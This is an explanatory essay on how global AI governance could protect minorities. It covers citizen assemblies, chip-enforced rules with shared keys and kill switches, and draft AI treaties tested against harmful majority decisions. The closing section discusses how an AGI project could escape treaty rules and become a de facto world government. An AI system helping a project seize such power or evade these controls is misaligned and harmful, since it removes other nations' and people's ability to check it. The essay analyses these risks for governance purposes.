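In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants read briefing material, discussed it in small online groups, questioned experts, and answered the same survey before and after. Afterward, majorities accepted that a chatbot may draw on a user's past conversations or behave like a human, provided users know. Meta chose the subject, so participants advised on how chatbots should behave but had no say over whether anyone should build more powerful ones.

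The same year, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked a roughly representative sample of about 1,000 American adults which rules a chatbot should follow. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes on them through Polis, an online tool that groups people by how they vote. Polis found two groups, and the researchers favoured statements that did well in both by scoring each statement roughly as the product of its support in the two groups. A statement with 90% support in one group and 20% in the other scored 0.18, while one with 60% in both scored 0.36.

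Anthropic trained a small model on the public's list of principles. It did about as well on language and mathematics tests as a model trained on the company's own principles, and it showed less bias across nine social categories, including race and disability. The public's list also included a principle that AI should be accessible to people with disabilities, which had no close match on the company's list. In this case a majority chose to protect a minority, but Polis would not reliably protect a very small one. People who make up 1% of a sample would rarely form a group of their own, so their objections would be lost in the average of a larger group.

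### A minority of 1% in an assembly of 100

A randomly chosen assembly will usually have the same majority as the population. If 60% of people want a measure that harms a minority, a random assembly of 100 has about a 97% chance of having a majority for it too, and a larger assembly makes this more certain. Requiring a two-thirds vote cuts the chance that the measure passes to about 9%, but gives almost no protection if 80% of people want the measure.

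A global assembly chosen by lot may include no one from a small minority. In an assembly of 100, a group that makes up 1% of the population gets one seat on average but has a 37% chance of getting none. Kenya, with 0.7% of the world's people, would have no member in about half of such assemblies. An assembly needs about 300 members to give a 1% group a 95% chance of at least one seat. Even then, if members talk at tables of ten, those at 29 of the 30 tables may never hear from the group.

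Organisers can reserve seats for groups that a random draw misses. British Columbia's 2004 assembly on electoral reform drew a man and a woman from each of 79 districts, found that none of them was Indigenous, and added two Indigenous members. A global assembly could do the same, but somebody would have to decide which groups qualify, and governments may object. Myanmar's government, for example, rejects the name Rohingya.

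Defenders of assemblies reply that deliberation matters more than how seats are distributed. They argue that members have no party to obey or election to win, and that they hear evidence most voters never see. In the 60% example, the measure would lose its majority if just ten of the 60 hostile members changed their minds.

There is some evidence that discussion can make people more supportive of a minority's inclusion. In 2007 a random sample of about 250 Bulgarians spent a weekend discussing policy towards the Roma. Support for separate Roma neighbourhoods fell from 43% to 21%, and support for closing segregated Roma schools and moving the children to mixed ones rose from 42% to 66%. These are large shifts on a subject where prejudice is strong, although they may not have lasted.

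Ireland is a weaker example than its fame suggests. In 2013, a convention of 66 citizens, 33 politicians and a chair voted 79% in favour of same-sex marriage, and 62% of voters approved it in a referendum two years later. Polls had shown majority support before the convention met, so its vote helped politicians act on a view that most voters already held.

People can also be included in a discussion and still go largely unheard. Christopher Karpowitz, Tali Mendelberg and Lee Shaker (2012) had 94 groups of five Americans decide how to redistribute money. In groups with few women that decided by majority, the women spoke much less than the men and had less influence. The gap disappeared when groups with few women had to decide unanimously. This suggests that an assembly's voting rule affects who is heard before the vote, although a lone member of a small ethnic minority may not behave as the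 women in this experiment did.

This favours reserving seats in an AI assembly for the people a decision would most affect, and requiring a high voting threshold to permit anything that could seriously harm them. It does not favour a high threshold for restricting dangerous training. Even a well-designed assembly would be a poor substitute for individual rights, because a persecuted group should not have to persuade 100 strangers to protect it.

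### People not yet born

A lottery cannot pick future people, so someone alive must speak for them. In a Japanese laboratory experiment, Yoshio Kamijo and colleagues (2017) had groups of three choose between taking more money and leaving more for later groups. Only 28% of ordinary groups chose the sustainable option, compared with 60% of groups in which one member was assigned to represent the later groups. An AI assembly could give some of its members the same role at almost no cost, but the sums in the experiment were small, and the effect may not hold when more is at stake.

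Some countries have created a permanent official to represent future generations. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, who can review public bodies and make recommendations. The bodies must respond, but can reject a recommendation if they explain why. Israel's parliament created a commissioner in 2001 who could comment on bills and, in practice, delay them. When the first term ended in 2006, parliament appointed no successor and later abolished the post.

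A guardian for future people in an AI treaty would need a term and powers that the council could not cut by an ordinary vote. Because the guardian would have to guess what future people want, a power to delay irreversible decisions would suit the post better than a permanent veto, which one official could use to stop AI development altogether. The delay might last six months, while independent experts estimate the risk.

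## Rules enforced by chips and shared keys

A majority can ignore a court, dismiss an inconvenient official or leave a post empty. Some researchers therefore want to build voting rules and basic rights into the chips that run AI, so that a rule change without enough support would have no effect. But a harmful rule with enough support would take effect just as reliably, and the outvoted states could no longer simply refuse to obey.

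### Digital signatures and k-of-n approval

A digital signature is a number that a signer computes from a message and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot forge one. If someone alters the message, the check fails.

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), AI chips already use signatures for secure boot, a feature that lets a chip run only system software approved by one party, usually the chip's manufacturer. With k-of-n approval, a group replaces that single signer, and a change takes effect only if at least k of the n key holders sign it.

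*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) applies this idea to large training runs, which would start only after several parties had signed. This could spread power, because nobody could begin a dangerous run alone, but it could also give great power to any party with a veto over technical progress. The signers would need enough information to judge a run, and companies may want to keep some of it secret.

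### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

The most detailed plan of this kind is for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, which the British research agency ARIA paid a small team to study. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a tamper-proof enclosure that would hold each AI chip and a second chip, the guarantee processor, which would handle everything going in and out. If someone tampered with the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the AI chip.

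The guarantee processor could prove facts about the chip's work without revealing the details, for example that the training of a model stayed below a compute threshold. It could also block any work that broke a set of rules. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, explain how states could control those rules:

1. During assembly, the manufacturer stores the public keys of the approvers, probably major states or blocs, in each guarantee processor.
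2. The approvers negotiate a new version of the rules, and all of them sign it.
3. Chip owners install the new version. The guarantee processor rejects it if a signature is missing.
4. Each version expires after a set time, such as three months, so owners have to keep installing new ones. A chip with an expired version stops working.
5. If the approvers cannot agree on a new version in time, an agreed share of them, such as a majority, can extend the old one.

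Without the last step, a single approver could shut down every chip by withholding its signature, and could demand large concessions in return for signing. But the share of approvers needed for an extension must not be too small. If one signature were enough, any state could keep the old rules in force by itself, and stricter rules might not bind everyone.

### Five states and four signatures

Suppose five states, A to E, are the approvers, and any three can extend the old version. The table compares requiring all five signatures with requiring only four.

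| Action | All five must sign | Four must sign |
|---|---|---|
| Impose a new rule on an approver that objects | Impossible | Any four states |
| Block a new rule | Any one state | Any two states |
| Keep the old rules in force | Any three states | Any three states |
| Stop all the chips by refusing both a new version and an extension | Any three states | Any three states |

A state needs n − k + 1 votes to block a change, which is two under the four-signature rule. Aarne and Petrie give the number as n − k.

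Requiring all approvers to sign protects each one from rules aimed at it. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a rule that slows down a type of chip or model used mainly in one state, as punishment or to make that state share its technology. Under the four-signature rule, A, B, C and D could do this to E. If an ordinary treaty body made this decision, E could refuse to comply and accept the consequences. With flexHEGs, E could decline to install the new version, but its chips would stop working when the old one expired. To hold out longer, E would need two of the four states that had just voted against it to sign an extension.

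Requiring every signature has the opposite weakness, because the approver most willing to take risks can block any tightening of the rules. Suppose new evidence shows that a permitted kind of training is dangerous, but E profits from it and refuses to sign a ban. Expiry dates give the others some leverage. If A, B and C refuse to extend the old version, all the chips stop within three months, including their own. Three states can therefore force a halt, even though a new rule needs all five signatures.

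The share of signatures needed for an extension therefore determines what happens when the states disagree. If E could extend the old rules alone, the dangerous training could continue indefinitely. If an extension needed all five signatures, any one state could stop everything. Aarne and Petrie think requiring unanimity might be defensible, since advanced AI could endanger everyone and should perhaps have the consent of every major power. In that case, they would apply the veto only to chips used for AI research, so that a dispute would not shut down critical services.

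Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on vetoes, although a state that did not know whether it would be outvoted might accept approval by only k of the n approvers as a check on the others. But requiring every approver to sign protects only the approvers. If all five approvers agreed, they could restrict the chips of the other 188 UN members. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could act together as one approver. The bloc would then need its own voting rule, and a member such as Kenya could be outvoted inside it.

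A general rule applies to every chip, whereas an operating licence is a signed permission that a particular device needs to work. Licences make it easier to stop one reckless developer, but also to cut off one disfavoured country. If a licence from any one of the five states is enough, a device stops working only when all five refuse, but if a licence needs all five signatures, any one state can switch the device off by refusing to sign.

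### A bill of rights for computation

Aarne and Petrie also propose a baseline ruleset, a fixed set of permissions that a chip would fall back on when its current rules expired. They compare it to a bill of rights. Unlike a legal right, it would not need a court to enforce it.

According to Petrie and colleagues, the baseline would always allow two kinds of computation. One is any work on a cluster of chips too small to be dangerous and with only a limited connection to other computers. The other is work that the authorities have permanently approved as safe, such as running a particular model with particular safeguards or a common scientific simulation.

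With a baseline, E's hospitals could still run an approved diagnostic model even if A, B, C and D passed a hostile rule. This would make k-of-n approval less threatening and a deadlock less damaging, because the chips would not stop altogether. But the baseline would not let E train frontier models, and Aarne and Petrie doubt that a major state would accept being shut out of frontier research indefinitely.

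The baseline's permanence makes it useful but also risky, because nobody could reliably make owners install a corrected version, and mistakes might last as long as the chips. A model that seemed safe when the authorities approved it might later turn out to have dangerous uses. Someone would also have to decide which work to approve, and a single state with that power could exempt its own projects from the common rules. Aarne and Petrie think early flexHEGs would probably have to do without a baseline because it is so hard to build.

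A baseline also protects computation even when it is used to harm people. A government could use a permanently approved image-recognition model to find members of a banned religion, and the other states could not withdraw the approval.

### Rules about future rules

A set of rules could also limit what later versions may contain. The most valuable limit for an outvoted state would be a ban on rules that discriminate against particular states. Aarne and Petrie think this would be hard to write in code, because the guarantee processor would need a precise test of what counts as discrimination. For example, a rule against clusters of more than 100,000 chips might affect only one country without naming it. The rule could be a sensible precaution or an attack on a competitor. Judging whether it is fair requires evidence about the danger and the alternatives, in addition to the chip count that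 a program can check.

Rules that can only be loosened, which Aarne and Petrie call a ratchet, are easier to enforce. The simplest way to build a ratchet is never to force owners to update, since they will then install only the versions that give them more freedom. Aarne and Petrie imagine states adopting a ratchet after a major AI accident. The first version would forbid nearly all large computations, and later versions would add exceptions as states learned what was safe.

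A ratchet would stop a majority from gradually tightening the rules on everyone else, but not from accepting more risk. In the earlier example of 100 states, the 60 with AI industries could still raise the compute threshold if they had enough signatures, and nobody could lower it afterwards, even if better algorithms made a lower threshold necessary.

### Split weights and kill switches

MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI plan, published by Forethought, uses shared keys to protect the model. If this is technically feasible, the project would encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the nine founders, and two thirds of the founders, or six, would have to agree to unlock them.

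MacAskill does not specify a method, but in 1979 Adi Shamir published a suitable way to split a secret key. In the simplest case, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each holder gets a different point on the line. Any two holders can combine their points to find the line and the secret, but a single holder learns nothing about the secret because a line through one point could cross the axis at any height. A system that needs six of nine holders uses a curve that takes six points to determine.

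Splitting the weights would partly restore the founders' condition missing from the appended draft treaty, at least for decisions that require unlocking a model. It would also let six founders unlock a model over US objections. After that, the split would give the other three no control over how anyone used the model.

MacAskill also wants kill switches in the project's data centres that the leaders of every founding country can access. Both measures are meant to deter the United States, which would host half of the computing power, from seizing the data centres once they had produced AGI. If each founder could use the switch alone, any one of them could shut down a running system, and so stop a harmful deployment that the other eight had approved.

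The same switch would let one founder interrupt services that many countries relied on, or threaten to do so to gain money or influence. If each of the nine founders had an independent 5% chance per year of using it without good reason, the chance of at least one such shutdown would be 37% a year. MacAskill suspects the United States would reject the idea, and mentions a milder version in which each founder owns a share of the chips and can destroy only that share.

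The draft treaty includes neither split weights nor kill switches. Under any version of the plan, countries other than the nine founders would have no keys or switches, so they would have to rely on at least one founder sharing their objections.

### What is ready in 2026

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026), Ansari rated the readiness of 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale. Physical inspections and export controls were ready to use. FlexHEGs and built-in off-switches still needed research and had no working prototypes, although the *flex HEGs memo* (2024) had expressed hope for convincing ones by the end of 2025. Shared cryptographic control of training runs got the lowest rating, "speculative". Its open problems include how to manage the keys and what to do when a signer does not respond.

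Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such hardware, and another four years to deploy it widely enough. If they had started in April 2026, they would finish between late 2031 and 2034.

Current systems check where chips are. Nvidia said on 30 November that it would require some foreign data centres to use its tracking tool, which already covers more than 100,000 processors, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would make chipmakers track advanced chips and report suspected diversions, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The bill would not let anyone switch off a diverted chip. Representative Bill Foster, one of its sponsors, plans a stricter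 bill next year that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

If the US government alone issued those licences, it would have the kind of control that shared keys are meant to prevent. Ansari considers this the main objection to remote disablement, because many states would refuse to let another government switch off their chips. A system that needed the consent of several states might be more acceptable, but nobody has designed one in detail.

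### Trust, chipmaking and harm outside the chip

States would rely on flexHEGs only if they trusted the factories that made them. Aarne and Petrie propose a public design, international staff in the factories and destructive testing of a random sample of devices. If inspectors tested one device in 1,000, they would have a 63% chance of testing at least one from a faulty batch of 1,000 (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63), but they would still have to recognise the fault. Rival blocs could also each supply a guarantee processor and require the two to agree. Countries outside both blocs would then need to trust only that the blocs were not working together.

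Chip-enforced rules would also bind some states more firmly than others. A state able to make its own advanced chips could gradually leave the system by making chips without guarantee processors, while Kenya could not. For now, no state has the whole supply chain at home. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that three companies make all the high-bandwidth memory these chips need and one makes the most advanced lithography machines. They judge that a secret factory could not produce frontier AI chips today. But they cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips that already exist, and they expect hidden chips to become the hardest part of the problem as dangerous training needs fewer of them.

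Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to ask whether one of two rival blocs would break such an agreement. They give continued cooperation a value of 1, and a lost race or a catastrophe a value of 0. If winning the race is worth W, the chance of catastrophe in a race is c, and the bloc that defects first wins with probability p, then defecting is worth

W(1 − c)p.

If the value of winning (W) is 1.5 and c is 10%, defecting is worthwhile only if p is above 74%. If W is 2, the threshold drops to 56%.

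The model gives a reason to be wary of enforcing rules through chips at all. If one bloc escaped the rules, the other might take a long time to free its own chips, which would raise p. Aarne and Petrie therefore think an agreement would probably be more stable if chips were used only to verify compliance and governments enforced the rules. This would also give a majority no new way to shut down a minority's computers. But a state that broke the rules would face only the usual political pressure, which a powerful state can often resist.

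Chips also cannot detect why someone wants a computation. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a search for security flaws, which looks the same whether the user plans to repair or exploit them. Other harmful council decisions, such as bombing a non-party's data centre or ending chip sales to a rival bloc, require no computation that a guarantee processor could block.

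## Four harmful decisions put to the drafts

A state or group under threat could rely on all of a treaty's safeguards at once, so a gap in one need not matter if another covers it. This section therefore tests the safeguards in the three most detailed plans together, against four harmful decisions that a majority might favour. The September 2025 treaty and the November 2025 agreement would prohibit superintelligence, while Intelsat for AGI would build AGI jointly. Their drafters expect negotiators to change the details, but negotiators who start from an existing text may also copy its gaps.

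### A known risk to everyone

Suppose the best evidence puts the risk of human extinction at 1%, and most governments still want to raise a training limit or release a new model.

Under the September treaty, the director-general would propose the higher limit and as few as six council members could approve it. Under the November agreement, the change would take effect unless the United States or China vetoed it. Intelsat for AGI would apparently let the United States raise the limit alone. Deploying a model under that plan would require two thirds of the votes and, in the plan's main text, the support of six of the nine founders.

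The two prohibition drafts include no vote on deployment. They ban the deployment of superintelligence, but a developer can release any model it trained within the limits. Their agencies may test such models only to decide whether the limits need revising.

An outvoted state's best legal argument would come from Article I of either prohibition draft, which forbids activities that "materially advance toward ASI". A much higher limit arguably permits such activities. However, a complaint can only be made against another party, so Kenya could complain about a state that used the higher limit but not about the council that set it. The same council would also hear the complaint.

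Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions, including a record of several years of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), an established consensus that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse. But the conditions appear only in the paper's discussion, not in the agreement's articles, so the United States and China could lift the ban without meeting any of them. Moving them into the articles would at least give an outvoted state specific conditions to cite.

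Intelsat for AGI has a similar gap. Its draft treaty defines safe models as those the project has tested extensively to minimise the risk of losing control, but sets no maximum risk. The project would also follow a "responsible scaling policy", the AI companies' term for rules about which safeguards a developer needs before it builds more capable systems. Setting that policy would require two thirds of the votes. The policy could include a maximum risk, but the same majority could presumably raise it later.

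The right to life is at stake. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that scientific, medical or defence goals could never justify AI development that ended in human extinction. Few governments would disagree, but they would be voting on a 1% chance of extinction and would expect to get the benefits and avoid extinction. None of the three drafts creates a body that could hear a claim based on the right to life.

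### A strike on a non-party's data centre

Suppose a state that has not joined trains a model with 3 × 10²⁴ operations, about as many as the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Both prohibition drafts would presume that the new run was aimed at building a superintelligence, even though DeepSeek-V3 was plainly not one.

Article XII of each draft lets a party take a "Protective Action" if it has credible evidence that a government or anyone else is trying to develop superintelligence or "imminently intends" to. The party may sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or destroy them by military force, provided the action is necessary and proportionate.

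Force should be a last resort, after measures such as sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. An attacker can skip these measures in emergencies and "time-sensitive situations", and a government could describe almost any large training run as time-sensitive.

The attacker must limit civilian harm where the mission allows, and may not use the attack for any purpose beyond stopping the project. When the attack begins, or as soon as security permits, the attacker must publish a statement that explains the purpose, identifies the targets and gives the conditions for stopping, but it does not have to publish its evidence. The attack ends when the agency certifies that the dangerous work has stopped, when the target verifiably gives up or destroys its chips, or when the attacker decides that the threat has passed.

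Neither draft requires approval before the attack. The council can recommend Protective Actions after it finds a violation, but a party does not need a recommendation to act. Under the September treaty, one council member could apparently carry out a strike even if the other 14 opposed it. The council reviews the action only afterwards, to decide whether it was necessary, proportionate and properly targeted, and has no deadline for doing so.

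The two versions of Article XII are almost identical and differ mainly in who conducts the review. Under the September treaty, eight council members could condemn an unjustified American strike, and the council would have to report its review to the conference of all parties. The November agreement has no such conference, and the United States could probably block a finding against itself. This is not quite certain because the agreement requires consensus only for "proactive" council decisions and does not define "proactive".

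If the council did condemn the strike, it could penalise the attacker as it would for any other violation, but neither draft mentions compensation for the victim. Only parties can file complaints, so the bombed state would first have to persuade a party to complain on its behalf. Its allies inside the treaty would also have promised not to retaliate against a "measured" Protective Action.

The United Nations Charter has a different order of steps, requiring approval before force unless a state is defending itself. Article 2(4) forbids states to threaten or use force against one another, and Chapter VII contains the exceptions. Article 42 lets the Security Council take military action if it considers sanctions inadequate. Article 51 allows self-defence without a prior vote, but only until the Council has acted, and the state must report what it does immediately. A bombed non-party could argue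 that it had suffered an armed attack and was entitled to fight back, so a mistaken strike could start a war.

Scher and colleagues cite Chapter VII as a precedent for Article XII, although Article XII leaves out the collective decision that Article 42 requires. Their other precedents include Stuxnet, a cyberweapon that the United States and Israel reportedly used to destroy Iranian centrifuges, and the two countries' air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. These attacks are evidence that worried governments will use force, but not that the law allows it.

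The drafters have a reasonable argument for addressing force openly. They expect governments that understood the danger to act anyway, and think a clear threat would deter better than an implied one. A written rule can also set limits. These reasons would hold even if the rule required a prior vote. The better argument against requiring one is that voting takes time, and that one permanent member of the Security Council could veto action against an ally's training run. Drafters could allow cyber sabotage and the seizure of chips without a vote, but require independent approval before any bombing.

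Scher and colleagues also expect that states could shut down most data centres without much collateral harm, so they do not require parties to build them away from cities. Recent attacks give some reason to doubt this. According to Mint's *Decoded*, Ukrainian drones struck three data centres of the Russian company Yandex in October 2026, disrupting email, payments and navigation. Iranian drones hit two Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026, and in September Amazon said it could not restore data stored only there.

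A data centre might not be a lawful target even in wartime. In general, attackers may strike an object only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. A private company's training run might fail this test, however dangerous it was. *Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, 2026) examines how Russia and Ukraine have justified their strikes.

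Inspections could prevent some mistaken strikes. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that the threat of attack gives states leverage to demand inspections of rival AI projects, and it recommends building data centres in remote places. The prohibition drafts let the council ask a non-party for information, but they include no procedure for a non-party to invite inspectors and clear itself.

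Article XII could also give outvoted states a dangerous way to respond to a higher training limit. It allows force against work that violates Article I, as well as work that exceeds the numerical limits. If the council raised the limit, a cautious state could attack a newly permitted run by claiming it was still aimed at superintelligence. The state would lose the legal presumption in its favour and need other evidence, but neither draft rules out an attack on a run the council has allowed.

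Intelsat for AGI has no article on force. Enforcement needs two thirds of the votes, but the draft treaty does not specify what enforcement may include. Its promise to respect the sovereignty of countries in good standing covers only the use of AI and capabilities resulting from it, so a raid by ordinary bombers might not break it.

### Cutting off a bloc

The prohibition drafts cut off non-parties automatically. The agency would normally refuse any sale of AI chips or chipmaking equipment to them. Sales of ordinary chips made with 28-nanometre or newer technology, the kind found in phones and many cars, would need its authorisation. Scher and colleagues add that parties could later stop non-parties from renting AI chips over the internet. They present access to chips as a reason to join.

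That incentive is fair only if every state can join, and neither draft has an article on how states join. Under Article 15 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can join an existing treaty if the treaty allows it, the negotiating states agreed to allow it, or all the parties accept it. If the final text also lacked such an article, a single hostile party might keep a country out and so deprive it of chips.

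A majority could also act against a bloc that had already joined. Eight council members under the September treaty, or the United States and China together under the November agreement, could find the bloc's states in violation and penalise them. Under the November agreement, either country could stop the sale of chipmaking equipment to any other party. Together, the two could also cap the world's yearly production of AI chips, and the agreement has no rule for sharing out the chips still produced.

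Intelsat for AGI relies on the status of "good standing". The benefits of this status are clearly meant for non-members, although the draft treaty in one place calls the countries that hold it "members". They get a fraction of the profits, paid access to some of the project's models, trade in AI products and a fair share of "newly-valuable resources", as well as the promises about sovereignty and persecution. The draft treaty reserves the right to buy frontier chips, such as Nvidia's H100, for members, so a bloc outside the project could follow every rule and still lack the chips.

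A country can lose its good standing if it attacks members or tries to train a model using more than 10²⁷ operations without permission. It would then lose all the benefits and all AI-related trade. MacAskill names China and Russia as countries that might not be in good standing, and suggests that chip suppliers promise not to sell to such countries. He would also invite China to join, but members with two thirds of the votes could reject its application.

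Each condition leaves room for a pretext:

- **The training limit can move.** If the United States used its majority to lower it to 10²⁵ operations, a country might lose its standing over a model that already existed, because the draft has no exception for past training. MIRI cites an estimate that developers had trained about 30 models above that level by 2025.
- **The country must prove that it has complied.** The condition is that it has "verifiably" not exceeded the limit, but the draft provides no inspectors who could confirm this.
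- **The ban on attacks is vague.** It covers cyberattacks and "other aggressive action" against members. Many large states spy through computer networks, and a majority might also count a ban on exports to a member as aggressive.

A two-thirds vote decides whether a country is in good standing, but the draft treaty does not specify what happens when neither side reaches two thirds. Suppose 60% of the votes support India's good standing and 40% oppose it. India lacks the status if a country needs two thirds to obtain it, but keeps the status if opponents need two thirds to remove it. With 52% of the votes, the United States could block a two-thirds majority in either case, so the missing default would determine whether it could deny India good standing or protect it.

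The draft also gives the accused country no hearing, no appeal and no way to regain its standing. The main text requires six founders to agree to major decisions, which might help, but its examples of major decisions do not include decisions about good standing. Under a safer rule, every country would count as in good standing until an independent panel found a breach, and would regain that status once the breach ended.

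### A minority inside a member state

Suppose a government wants an AI system that finds followers of a banned religion from phone records and camera images.

Under the prohibition drafts, it probably wouldn't need anyone's permission. Both let parties keep using existing AI, and neither regulates what they use it for. Only a new training run above 10²² operations would need approval. Neither the September treaty's agency nor the November agreement's American and Chinese inspectors would have a duty to protect the minority.

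Inspectors monitoring the government's data centre might learn about the system, but their task would be to detect forbidden training, so they could not report the persecution as a violation. An engineer who exposed the system would not qualify for whistleblower protection either, because it would not break the treaty or threaten human extinction.

Intelsat for AGI offers such a minority more, but little of it is enforceable. The preamble to its draft treaty defines beneficial AGI partly as AI that helps "to protect individual rights". Its definition of safety covers help for "rogue actors" with catastrophic plans, which would not obviously include a member government persecuting its own people. Deciding when to deploy a model requires two thirds of the votes. The draft does not specify who decides what governments may do with the model afterwards, so that decision could fall to an ordinary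 majority, which means the United States, or to each government alone.

In the table below, "outside law" means human rights law and the courts or committees that apply it to the state concerned. "Main text" refers to the founders' condition that the appended Intelsat for AGI treaty omits.

| Decision and draft | Who must agree | Who can block | Right that applies | Who reviews | What the victim can do |
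|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk to everyone, September | Director-general and as few as six council members | Eight council members by voting no, or six by staying away | Right to life; Article I | Nobody | Complain about a state that uses the higher limit |
| Risk to everyone, November | The United States and China | Either | Right to life; Article I | Nobody | The same |
| Risk to everyone, Intelsat for AGI | Higher limit: the United States. Deployment: two thirds of votes; main text adds six founders | Higher limit: nobody. Deployment: usually the United States; main text adds any four founders | Right to life | Not stated | Not stated |
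| Strike, September | The attacker alone | Nobody | UN Charter's ban on force | Council majority, afterwards | Seek a party to complain; give up its chips; fight back |
| Strike, November | The attacker alone | Nobody | UN Charter's ban on force | The United States and China, afterwards | The same |
| Strike, Intelsat for AGI | Not stated; two thirds of votes if force counts as enforcement | Not stated | UN Charter's ban on force; perhaps the promise on sovereignty | Not stated | Not stated |
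| Cut-off, September | Non-parties: automatic. Parties: council majority | Non-parties: not stated. Parties: eight council members | None in the draft | Nobody | Non-parties: join, if the parties allow it |
| Cut-off, November | Non-parties: automatic. Parties: the United States and China | Non-parties: not stated. Parties: either of the two | None in the draft | Nobody | The same |
| Cut-off, Intelsat for AGI | Two thirds of votes | Usually the United States, but the default is not stated | None after loss of standing | Not stated | Apply to join |
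| Persecution, September | Nobody for existing or small models | Nobody | Outside law | Outside law | Use outside law |
| Persecution, November | The same; two inspectors for larger training runs | Either inspector, for larger runs | Outside law | Outside law | Use outside law |
| Persecution, Intelsat for AGI | Deployment: two thirds of votes. Later uses: not stated | Deployment: usually the United States. Later uses: not stated | Preamble; outside law | Outside law | Use outside law |

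### When a minority blocks a halt

A minority can also use the rules to prolong a danger. Suppose a model begins to show alarming abilities during a permitted training run, and most governments want to stop the run.

The September treaty handles this fairly well. If monitoring reveals worrying capabilities or behaviour, the agency can order a pause and maintain it until the agency considers the run safe. The article on training requires no council vote for a pause, so six reluctant states could not prevent one by staying away. They could still obstruct a permanently lower training limit.

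In the November agreement, the technical body has the same power to order a pause, but the United States or China can veto its decisions. If the run were in China, China could use its veto to keep it going even if every other party wanted to stop it. An American inspector must approve the run before it starts, but the agreement does not specify whether the inspector can withdraw that approval later. One added sentence could settle this. Without it, a government that had failed to get a pause might invoke Article XII and use force.

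Under Intelsat for AGI, the run would belong to the project itself. Starting or stopping a run is not on the list of major decisions, so the United States, with 52% of the votes, could continue the run even if all eight other founders objected.

It is less clear which voting rule would cover withdrawing a model after its release. Deciding "when to deploy a model" takes two thirds of the votes, and if the same threshold applies to withdrawal, slightly more than a third of the votes could keep a dangerous model in use. Drafters could instead let any group large enough to block a model's release also suspend it afterwards. To stop a few members from using the threat of suspension to extract concessions, the suspension could lapse after 30 days unless a majority extended it.

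### Could the strongest AI power ignore the rules?

All these rules work only if governments still obey them after building an extremely powerful AI. In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), MacAskill and his colleague Rose Hadshar explain why they might not. Whoever builds the first AGI must choose the rules it follows, and the obvious choice is to give the project's own board final authority. If the AGI then helped to build better AI very quickly, the project could have superintelligence while everyone else was far behind. The project might automate almost the whole economy, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop rivals from catching up. That would make it a world government in practice, and other countries' votes would count only if it let them.

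MacAskill and Hadshar do not treat this as certain. It depends on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid progress lasts, how much the project needs outsiders and who runs it. A government could take control of a private company, and other countries might restrain a single government by threatening war or withholding chipmaking equipment. They would find it harder to restrain a coalition with more military power and the whole chip supply chain. The founders of Intelsat for AGI might therefore restrain one another while making the project more dangerous to everyone else.

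One reply is to divide control among several governments. In MacAskill and Hadshar's simple model, each democratic leader has a 20% chance of wanting to make the project autocratic. If n leaders would have to cooperate to do so and their aims are independent, the chance that all of them want this is 0.2ⁿ, or 4% for two leaders and 0.16% for four.

The voting rule determines n. If major decisions need six founders' votes, the chance is about 0.006%. If the United States can make them alone, as one reading of the appended treaty allows, the chance returns to 20%. The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because a crisis or a political movement could push several democracies towards authoritarian rule at once.

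Divided control gives less protection to countries that have no share in it. MacAskill and Hadshar argue that moving from one ruler to a coalition representing 100 million people adds far more moral diversity than moving from a coalition to all of humanity. That may be true if the aim is to represent many moral views, but it is a weak argument for excluding countries that need protection, because nine democracies with varied moral views could still agree to cut off a tenth country.

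The other reply is to make commitments before anyone knows who will hold power. MacAskill and Hadshar favour temporary terms with a set date for renegotiation, fixed voting weights, and benefits and credible assurances for outsiders. Fixed weights matter because AGI might let a country multiply its population, for example by creating digital citizens, and take over any system that gave each person a vote.

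A government with superintelligence could break a written promise, so early commitments need to have practical effects before it gains that power. America's partners have the most leverage while America still needs them. In MacAskill's plan, Forethought lists threats the partners could make, such as withholding lithography machines, closing their markets to American AI or banning their citizens from working on it. Before the training run that might produce AGI, the partners could use this leverage to insist on split model weights and a model specification that makes the AI loyal to no single country.

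An AI that refused an unlawful order from its own government would restrain that government without needing a court. But making its specification impossible to change would also prevent anyone from correcting mistakes in it. Requiring six of the nine founders to agree to any change would be a reasonable compromise. The United States could not rewrite the specification alone, though countries outside the nine would still have no say.

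This also requires an AI that reliably follows its specification, and Scher and colleagues do not think developers know how to build one. They would ban building superintelligence for now, so nobody could use it to escape a treaty. The ban would still have to hold against the United States and China, whose existing weapons would let them defy it.
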